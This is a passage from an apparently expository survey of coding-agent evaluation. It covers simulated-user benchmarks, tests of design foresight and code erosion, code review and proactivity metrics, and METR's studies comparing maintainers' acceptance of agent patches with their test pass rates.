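The study shows that replays can change people's minds, but not that the change leads them to the right agent. Reading any three short conversations might change a prediction based mostly on reputation. The replays also ran in partly reconstructed projects with no network access or installed dependencies, which may have made the stronger models' advantages harder to see. A follow-up could let participants use their new first choice for a few weeks and see whether they keep it.

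### Remembering a user from one session to the next

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can use earlier sessions to learn a user's preferences, such as how they like their files and when they'll answer questions. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes.

One benchmark simulates developers using 15 profiles derived from 453 real sessions. Each profile describes how a developer communicates and codes. For example, one simulated developer replies in fewer than 15 words, answers only the first of several questions and refuses to answer any once work has begun. The benchmark pairs the profiles with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each reduced to a vague request. The agent can question the simulated developer and read 20 of that developer's past sessions.

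The researchers' own system adds a second agent that summarises the past sessions and advises the coding agent on what the user probably wants. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system resolved 59.7% of the issues, while a standard coding agent resolved 18.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) Access to the history didn't help by itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent that searched the raw sessions resolved 14.4%, compared with 18.7% for the standard agent.

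SWE-bench's tests don't check how someone names branches or writes comments, so the large gain from remembering preferences probably came mostly from the agent learning how to get answers, for example by asking its most important question first. That skill is useful but narrower than knowing what a user wants. The history may also be unusually easy to learn from, because GPT-5 rewrote the past messages to fit each profile more closely.

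The simulated developers also rated their satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for the system with memory and 2.57 for the standard agent. In a check of 30 ratings, human scores correlated with the simulator's at 0.86. Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks, which most studies of this kind don't do. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12.1% after changes. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that they found the suggestions acceptable but not that memory made their work faster or better.

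### Too patient, too informed and too consistent

Language models trained to be helpful tend to simulate helpful users, which could greatly affect scores. The standard agent resolved 18.1% of the issues with Zhou and colleagues' developers and 51.9% of the same issues in Ambig-SWE, where the simulated user has no difficult habits. The opening requests also differ, so the developers' impatience may not explain the whole gap.

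Simulated users can also have more information than real users would. The simulator in ToM-SWE gets the full issue and hints from the developers' discussion of it, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too knowledgeable and compliant. The simulator in SWE-WhatIf gets the result of every command the agent runs, while a real user may only skim the final message. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) limits this advantage by giving its simulator only the issue text, without the solution or the tests. A second step checks each reply for invented facts and for claims to have run code, which the simulator cannot do.

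Human annotators found no defects in 97.5% of 120 simulated dialogues, compared with 82.5% when the researchers removed the checking step. But a defect meant departing from the issue, losing track of the goal or claiming an impossible action, so a simulated user could pass despite being far more patient than real users. King and Flanigan also found that the success rates of four models fell by 10 to 28 percentage points on a sample of 50 tasks when the simulated user stopped replying after the opening request.

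Kim and colleagues also looked for lapses in the opposite direction by comparing the replays with what the real user had done. The table shows the share of replays in which each simulator made a given error at least once.

| Simulator | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Failed to step in | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
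| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A model assigned these labels, and its agreement with one of the researchers was substantial but imperfect. The SWE-Together simulator was too passive in nearly every replay, probably because it had no suitable message once an agent diverged from the recorded session. The SWE-WhatIf simulator stepped in more reliably, but in about half of its replays it demanded work that the real user had never requested, so an agent could lose points for not doing that work.

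The consistency of simulated users is harder to fix. SWE-Interact uses one persona throughout, and its user never forgets or regrets a requirement. *SWE-Journey* (2026) derives four personas from real interactions and uses longer tasks to draw out more turns. More personas add variety between users, but each user may still be more consistent than a real person, who can contradict what they said days earlier.

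Most of these simulated users also can't take part in all the ways a real user can. In SWE-Together, the simulator can't interrupt the agent, edit a file or see the program's interface. A real accountant might stop the agent after ten seconds, or notice that the new button covers the search box. Asuka-Bench lets its user see the page, and SWE-Touch covers users who edit the code during a session. The agent then has to notice the edits, resolve any conflicts with its own work and recheck whatever they affect. According to SWE-Touch, current models largely lack these abilities, which a simulator that only sends messages can't test.

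## Testing foresight and architectural choices

Copying the permission check into the export button causes harm only when someone changes the original rule, so a test that ends once the accountant has a correct file can't detect the problem. An evaluator can keep sending requests until the early design choices matter, or ask an agent directly to judge a design.

### What the third request costs

Suppose the accountant asks for three things over a few weeks: a button that exports orders as CSV, the same button on the invoices page, and Excel files on both pages. One agent writes the export code into each page, while another writes one shared function that both pages call. The table gives invented but plausible counts of the new lines of code each agent writes for each request.

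| Request | Code in each page | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Export orders as CSV | 30 | 35 |
| Same button for invoices | 30 | 5 |
| Excel files on both pages | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Both designs pass the same tests after the first request, and the shared function looks slightly wasteful. By the third request, the shared function halves the work. The simpler design would have been better if the accountant had stopped after the first request, so a fair test needs later requests that a sensible engineer could have expected. Those requests also have to be hidden from the agent until they are made, since an agent that can read all three at the start doesn't need foresight.

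The pass rate may barely reflect the difference between the two designs. If an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each place it edits, the first design, which needs two edits for the third request, fails it 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, and the second, which needs one, fails it 5% of the time. A capable agent can make up for a poor design by doing more work, so the evaluator should record how much work each request takes as well as whether it succeeds. Fixes made after a change is merged are evidence of this extra work in real projects, but nobody can rerun a project's history with the other design.

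### Agents that have to extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in all. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each checkpoint it receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation or any later specification.

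One problem is to build a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It also supports JavaScript and C++.
3. It matches the structure of code, such as any call to a given function, rather than just its text.
4. It selects matches by more complex rules and fixes them automatically.
5. It also supports Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that ties its first version to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints. An agent that treats every search as a text search will have trouble at the third checkpoint.

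The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. The hidden tests are black-box tests, which run the finished program without calling its internal functions. They can't fail a good design for lacking a function with a particular name, as the pylint test in OpenAI's audit did.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the code passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did best of 15 models, strictly solving 14.8% of the checkpoints. It solved 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, and 66.8% when only tests of behaviour stated or shown in the specification counted. No model strictly solved every checkpoint of any problem. These are no longer the leading models, and current ones may do much better.

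Poor design can't explain all of these failures. Even at the start, when there was no earlier code to build on, the models passed the tests of stated behaviour about 2.5 times as often as they passed the full set of tests for the current checkpoint. They were missing edge cases, as agents do on ordinary benchmarks. By the end of the problems, the ratio had grown to 5.4. That growth is better evidence that early decisions were causing trouble, though the later checkpoints may also have been harder in themselves.

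### Scoring the code for erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code directly. Their first measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of branching points plus one. Each function has a "mass":

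mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, and three functions of complexity 4 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72 and each small one has a mass of 4 × 3 = 12. Erosion is 72/108, or 67%.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are redundant:

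verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines.

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as building a list step by step when a built-in filter would do.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a careful programmer would have written one helper function.

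Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human Python repositories. The human code also deteriorated more slowly. This comparison is suggestive, but the agents' programs were small and new, while most of the human projects were established. The rates of deterioration are even harder to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit (one recorded change to a repository) may alter a single line.

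Both measures are also easy to satisfy without improving the design. Splitting the function of complexity 12 into two arbitrary halves could reduce erosion from 67% to zero. The verbosity score counts a copied permission check the same as any other repeated lines, even though this copy could leak data. A maintainer would recognize this difference and could include it in a rubric.

An experiment with prompts gives another reason to doubt that low erosion makes code much easier to extend. The researchers told agents to avoid a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but it strictly solved only 9.2% of the checkpoints, down from 14.8%. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote cleaner code, but its solve rate stayed at 11.2%. If cleaner code were much easier to extend, we would expect the agents to solve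 more of the later checkpoints. The experiment provides no evidence of such a benefit, though the extra instructions may have hidden one by distracting the agents from edge cases.

### Bringing an old project up to date

Instead of an empty folder, an evaluator can start with a real project and its history. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, chose 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. The two versions in a pair are separated by an average of 233 days and 71 commits. The agents receive the earlier version and have to change it until it passes the tests of the later one. (The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

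Two agents, normally using the same model, work in a loop of up to 20 rounds:

1. A program runs the later version's tests on the current code.
2. An architect agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements, which describe behaviour and leave the implementation open.
3. A programmer agent changes the code to meet them, without running the tests itself.

After each round, a program measures how far the code has come. Suppose the earlier version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150. Code that passes 120 has closed 20/50 of the gap and scores 0.4. If the code falls below its starting point, the formula divides the loss by the original 100 tests, so code that passes only 90 scores −0.1. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

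EvoScore = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ᴺ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where *a*₁ to *a*ᴺ are the scores after each of *N* rounds. With γ = 1, all rounds count equally. A larger γ gives more weight to the later rounds, on the theory that maintainable code is code that can still be changed correctly later on. The choice of γ can reverse a ranking, as these two imaginary agents show.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
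|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick start, then decline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Slow start, then progress | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In tests of 20 models, raising γ lowered the rankings of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax and raised those of models from Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Most models broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided doing so in more than half.

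Measuring later correctness is sensible, but SWE-CI tests foresight less directly than its long histories suggest. The architect has the final tests from the first round on and picks the failures that seem most urgent, so the agents don't work through the 71 commits in order. The programmer's instructions allow it to read the test files too. An agent can therefore look up much of what the code will have to do. Low scores in late rounds may also mean only that the hardest requirements are left, since the models made most of their progress in the first four rounds. Orlanski and colleagues add that an agent working in a human project never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions, because humans have already made the important ones.

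SWE-CI also shows how much ratings of code quality can depend on the metric. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models usually scored better than the human code on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length. But all 20 usually scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which accounts for complexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned surface style better than maintainable structure. That conclusion depends on the index predicting how hard code is to change, which a further experiment can test.

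### The same follow-up request on human and agent code

The best recent test of this kind holds the later request fixed and varies only who wrote the code beneath it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built it from 1,377 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks:

1. The researchers delete the contents of the relevant functions but keep their names and inputs.
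2. An agent writes the missing code. The task continues only if this code passes the old tests and hasn't already resolved the benchmark's issue.
3. The agent then tries to resolve that issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human original.

Because both starting points pass the same earlier tests, a difference in the third step points to something those tests didn't measure. The table shows average results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on the tasks that all four models could continue.

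| Type of follow-up | Tasks | Change in pass rate on agent code, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −4.1 |
| New feature | 104 | −6.3 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −8.2 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −6.8 |

The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on its own code in some comparisons, and each model had only one try at each task, so many of the individual differences could be chance. The overall pattern is probably not chance, because across all models, the attempt on human code succeeded in 64.3% of the 454 pairs where the two attempts had different outcomes.

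Patel and colleagues then tested whether cyclomatic complexity and three similar measures of the code written in the second step could predict which attempt would succeed. None of the four did. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version reported an error. When it had, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. But a model grader could trace only 20.6% of the failures on agent code to such changes, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

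These results are strong evidence against using simple code metrics as a substitute for measuring later success, at least for changes of this size. They are weaker evidence about architecture, because the agent had to keep the original functions and their inputs and couldn't divide the program differently. The follow-up tests come from the human project and may reject error handling that is different but equally sound. Because the projects are public, a model may also have memorized the later human code. A version with new, private projects and whole modules to design would address these problems, but it would cost far more to build.

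### Why long tasks need not test foresight

Giving agents longer tasks would not necessarily avoid these problems. The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. It measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent usually works several times faster than the human.

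METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, one way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* determines how fast success declines with length. With *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, it always solved about a third and always failed about a third.

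METR (2026), announcing the second version of its task set, estimated that the horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for that task set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, only five of which had measured human times. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026), analysing its modelling assumptions, found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

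Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

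Long tasks require some planning, since a bad early decision can ruin later work. But METR designed most of its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The agent knows from the start what the finished work must do, and nobody asks for a change afterwards. The accountant's three requests might take a human programmer an hour in total, but they test foresight about unstated needs better than a much longer, well-specified debugging task would.

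A long series of requests can mainly test reliability rather than foresight. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a small web server and then change it 100 times. The instructions stated everything needed to pass, and a run ended at the first failure. Without feedback from the tests, the best combination of model and agent software passed an average of 6.2 rounds, counting the initial build. If every round had the same chance *q* of success, the average would be about *q*/(1 − *q*), so 6.2 corresponds to *q* = 86%. Even an agent with a 99% chance per round would complete all 101 rounds only 36% of the time. An agent with excellent foresight could therefore fail because of one careless error.

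Sobal and colleagues also found that showing agents the failed tests and letting them retry increased the number of rounds passed by up to 12 times. Many of the failures were therefore mistakes the agents could fix once they knew about them, rather than designs that could no longer be extended. To test foresight, an evaluator could use a few related requests and compare how much work each design needs for the last one, instead of counting how many requests an agent completes before failing.

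### Choosing among other people's proposals

Judging a design by its later consequences is slow, and ordinary bugs obscure the result. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) includes tasks that test design judgement directly. It draws on more than 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, and in about half of them the model acts as the engineering manager. The model is given the issue, the code as it was before the fix and several solutions proposed by freelancers, and must choose one. Its answer is correct if it matches the original manager's choice.

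This isolates part of the skill well. The model writes no code, so a typo can't spoil its answer, but it still has to distinguish, for instance, a proposal that fixes the cause of a bug from one that only hides the symptom.

But the manager's choice may not be the only sound one. Suppose that two of four proposals are equally good. A model that always recognises both but has to guess which one the manager preferred will score 50%, while a model that picks at random from all four will score 25%. A manager may also prefer a proposal for reasons unrelated to design, such as because it arrived first or came from a trusted freelancer. An evaluator could have several engineers mark every acceptable proposal and count any of those as correct. The grader in SWE-RPG similarly accepts plans that differ from the reference.

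Choosing a good design is also different from producing one. In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the manager's choice in about 45% of the tasks in the public subset but completed only about 26% of the programming jobs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can pick the right proposal by chance but is unlikely to write working code that way. Still, a manager task shows the model at least one good design, whereas an agent adding an export button has to think of the shared function itself. Conversely, an agent might habitually write tidy code without being able to explain why one proposal is better than another. Having the same agent propose a design and then choose among several would show how closely the two skills are related.

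METR's November update included both kinds of task, though outside software design. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Current models fell short at both producing and judging open-ended work, even as they continued to improve on work that a program can check. Neither task is strong evidence of whether a model would notice a badly placed permission check.

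### Finding flaws in other people's changes

In a manager task, someone else has already narrowed down the options, whereas a code reviewer gets a single change and has to find any flaws in it. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's open benchmark for agents that review code. The benchmark uses pull requests chosen to be representative of those on GitHub, and its reference list of flaws draws on more than one source.

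Using several sources matters because human reviewers rarely write down everything that is wrong. Suppose a change has ten flaws and the reviewers mentioned four. An agent that reports six real flaws, including two of those four, has found 60% of the flaws with no false alarms. A benchmark that relies only on the reviewers' comments would credit the agent with finding 50% of the flaws and count two thirds of its reports as wrong.

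Benchmarks based on human comments can therefore underrate an agent, though they still show whether it notices what people consider worth raising. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 pull requests. When the models could see only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the issues the humans had raised. This is a harsh test of architectural judgement, since a reviewer who can't see the rest of the project can't know that a function for the permission check already exists.

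More recent results for serious bugs are better. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a redesign of GitHub's Copilot review tool in which several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and the tool merges their comments. With a budget of $3, mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%.

An agent that scores well at finding critical bugs may still have poor architectural judgement. A copied permission check, for example, works correctly at the time of review, so it may not be listed as a bug. To measure design judgement, a review benchmark would have to score comments about structure separately from comments about existing faults. It would also need to include sound changes, because otherwise an agent could score well by objecting to every design.

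### Deciding what to raise without being asked

Every test so far begins when someone gives the agent a task. A colleague with foresight might speak up unprompted, for example to warn the accountant that the export will freeze once the company has more orders. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) proposes scoring this ability instead of task completion. The unit of behaviour is an "insight", a judgement about what matters next for the developer, based on evidence from the project. At each moment the agent can notify the developer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent. It should choose the action whose expected benefit most outweighs the disruption to the developer. This extends the earlier rule for asking questions to moments when nobody has asked for anything.

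In the main example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. The developer is busy with an unrelated incident and nothing in the project is failing, so the agent should stay silent. Later, the developer starts changing the checkout code, the project's automatic checks begin to show warnings, and the team agrees to migrate that week. The agent should now notify the developer. If the developer then asks it to handle routine migration work, it should draft the change.

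The proposal has three measures. The first, Insight Decision Quality (IDQ), is the average score of the agent's decisions:

IDQ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ᵀ) / *T*,

where each of the *T* decisions scores between 0 and 1. An agent that notified the developer at all three moments might score 0 for the premature warning, 1 for the timely one and 0.5 for sending a message when it should have drafted the change. Its IDQ would be 0.5.

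The Context Grounding Score measures how well evidence supports each message. It combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1, but a message scores zero if the evidence doesn't support its claims. Suppose a warning should cite five facts, and the agent cites three of them plus an irrelevant one. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, so it scores 67%.

The third measure, Learning Lift, compares an agent that can learn from the developer's reactions with a copy that can't. It is the learning agent's IDQ minus the copy's IDQ on the same later decisions. It would show, for instance, whether an agent learns to hold back minor warnings while a developer is concentrating.

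Bui and Evangelopoulos present no measurements, and a benchmark would need to stop IDQ from rewarding agents that never send a message. Most moments in a working day don't require one. If only 5 of 100 decisions do, a silent agent will have an IDQ of at least 95%, because even a missed warning can't score below zero. It will have no grounding score, since it has sent no messages to check. Reporting two separate figures, the share of necessary warnings given and the number of needless interruptions, would expose such an agent.

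The reference decisions may be harder to settle. Annotators must decide when a developer would have wanted a warning, using only what the agent could have known at the time. Developers differ in how much interruption they tolerate, so the proposal allows for several acceptable actions at a given moment. It also recommends recording the messages an agent considered but withheld. Without that record, an evaluator can't distinguish an agent that noticed the retirement notice and sensibly waited from one that never noticed it.

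## Asking experts whether they would accept the work

A maintainer who reads the export button's code can object to the copied permission check without waiting for someone to change the original rule. An evaluator can therefore show maintainers an agent's patches and ask whether they would merge them.

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers whether they would accept code changes to their projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human changes that their projects had already merged.

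### How the panel worked

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing framework pytest. They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers judged their reviews to be high quality, which gave them a reason to read carefully without favouring acceptance or rejection. The three projects supply 19% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents' test scores on these issues were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

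The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The review went as follows:

1. The researchers removed leftover debugging files from each patch and uploaded it to a private copy of the project on GitHub, in the state the project was in at the time of the issue.
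2. The maintainers reviewed the patches in waves. No issue appeared twice in the same wave.
3. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection.
4. They also estimated how far the patch had come towards one they could merge, from 0% to 100%, and how confident they were in their decision.

The researchers asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, with two exceptions. The automatic checks that projects normally run on every pull request wouldn't work on such old code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

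The reviewers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR acknowledges that this blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember a change the project had merged or recognise an agent's style. Seeing the same issue several times could also have made the reviewers stricter or more lenient, but their decisions showed no sign of this from wave to wave.

A patch that failed the hidden tests counted as rejected. To check whether any valid patches had failed the tests, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that barely changed the results, though the researchers hadn't chosen the 31 patches at random.

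### Rejecting changes that had already been merged

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although each had once satisfied a maintainer of the same project. METR treated this figure as the best that an agent could be expected to achieve and adjusted the agents' results accordingly:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the agent's patches accepted / share of human changes accepted.

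If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human change passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These figures imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes.

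The table shows how the gap varied and how fast it grew with the models' release dates. Figures in brackets are standard errors. All rows except the first use adjusted rates.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
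| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is well supported, since it appears in all three projects and is much larger than its standard error. The evidence for the trend is weak because it comes from five models, and the trend nearly disappears without GPT-5 and reverses for scikit-learn. METR calls the trend only suggestive.

Even a real trend of this kind wouldn't mean that agents' code was getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 60% of the patches that pass the tests. An agent that passes 30% of the tasks then has an acceptance rate of 18%, which is 12 points below its pass rate. A later agent that passes 70% has an acceptance rate of 42%, which is 28 points below. The gap has more than doubled, although a passing patch is as likely to be accepted as before.

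### Is it right to divide by 68%?

Dividing by the baseline is correct if reviewers wrongly reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. But reviewers who reject some good patches probably also accept some bad ones. If they accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% corresponds to a true rate of (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, rather than 50%, by the formula used earlier for grading errors in hidden tests.

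The human changes may also be a poor guide to how reviewers treat agents' patches. Most of these changes had been reviewed and revised before their projects merged them, so any remaining objections were likely to be small. On average, the maintainers rated them as 90% of the way to a mergeable patch, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. An agent's first attempt is more likely to be borderline, and reviewers disagree more about borderline patches. That could make the adjusted rate too high or too low, depending on whether most of the patches are good enough to merge.

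The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Putting those limits into the formula gives an adjusted gap of 16 to 29 points. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. If maintainers accepted some human changes because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the agents' adjusted rates are too low.

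Having two people review the same patch would measure disagreement more directly. Scikit-learn had two maintainers on the panel, but the researchers divided its patches between them at random, so the study can't show how often the two would have agreed. Without that data, it makes sense to report both gaps. The unadjusted figure counts every rejection against the agent, and the adjusted one makes a generous allowance for the reviewers. The agents fall well short of their test scores either way.

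### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch for not resolving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, which included verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance, but many of its failures were now due only to quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the recent Claude models.

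Some of these rejections are ordinary false passes, where the tests missed a bug. Rejections for quality come closer to measuring architectural judgement, but the same label would cover both a badly named variable and a copied permission check. None of the labels distinguishes a misunderstood request from a programming mistake, or identifies a lack of foresight. An evaluator interested in tacit capabilities could also ask which expectation the patch violated and where the agent could have found it.

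METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. They also all used the same setup, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. Overlooking missing tests favoured the agents. The lack of automatic checks could have helped or hurt them, since maintainers may miss a fault that a check would have caught, or reject a patch over a formatting error that its author would normally have fixed before review.

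The models are now more than a year old, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current agents. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The study estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. At Becker's pace, the second figure would reach 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months. But the test-based figure would keep rising too, so benchmark scores could remain just as misleading even as agents became much more useful.

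### Eighteen harder tasks

The changes in the March study were small, with human versions averaging about 17 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier review of harder work, in which the human versions averaged over 500 lines. That review used 18 issues from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, drawn from a trial of how AI affects experienced developers' speed. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

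Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then read one run for each of 15 issues, including four runs that had passed, and compared each one with the human change. They judged none of the 15 ready to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
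| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

One stdlib issue asked for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent's version passed all the tests, but it counted the characters with new code even though the library already had a function for that. It also added checks the project didn't need. This is the same mistake as copying the permission check, though with less serious consequences.

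The agent's instructions help show which of these problems involved unstated expectations. They included running the project's formatting checks and submitting the code used for testing, but not updating the documentation. Three of the four passing runs had poor documentation, so the agent had probably failed to infer what the project expected. Three of the four also had formatting or type errors, which are harder to attribute to incomplete instructions.

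METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to make an average patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the original developers took, so a rejected patch could still have saved a good deal of work. Both estimates are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects. On one task, the reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions whether a function should return the list it had been given or return nothing, which a maintainer would probably have known.

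None out of 15 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent with a true acceptance rate of 10% would still fail all 15 about a fifth of the time. A reader of *METR Research Update* on the discussion site LessWrong said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted, and asked for a repeat with another model. The March study partly addresses this objection, since it found a large gap across five models, but its tasks were much easier.

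### Epoch AI grades its own work

Experts can also judge whether an agent's work is good enough for their own workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch AI staff do in their jobs. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task.

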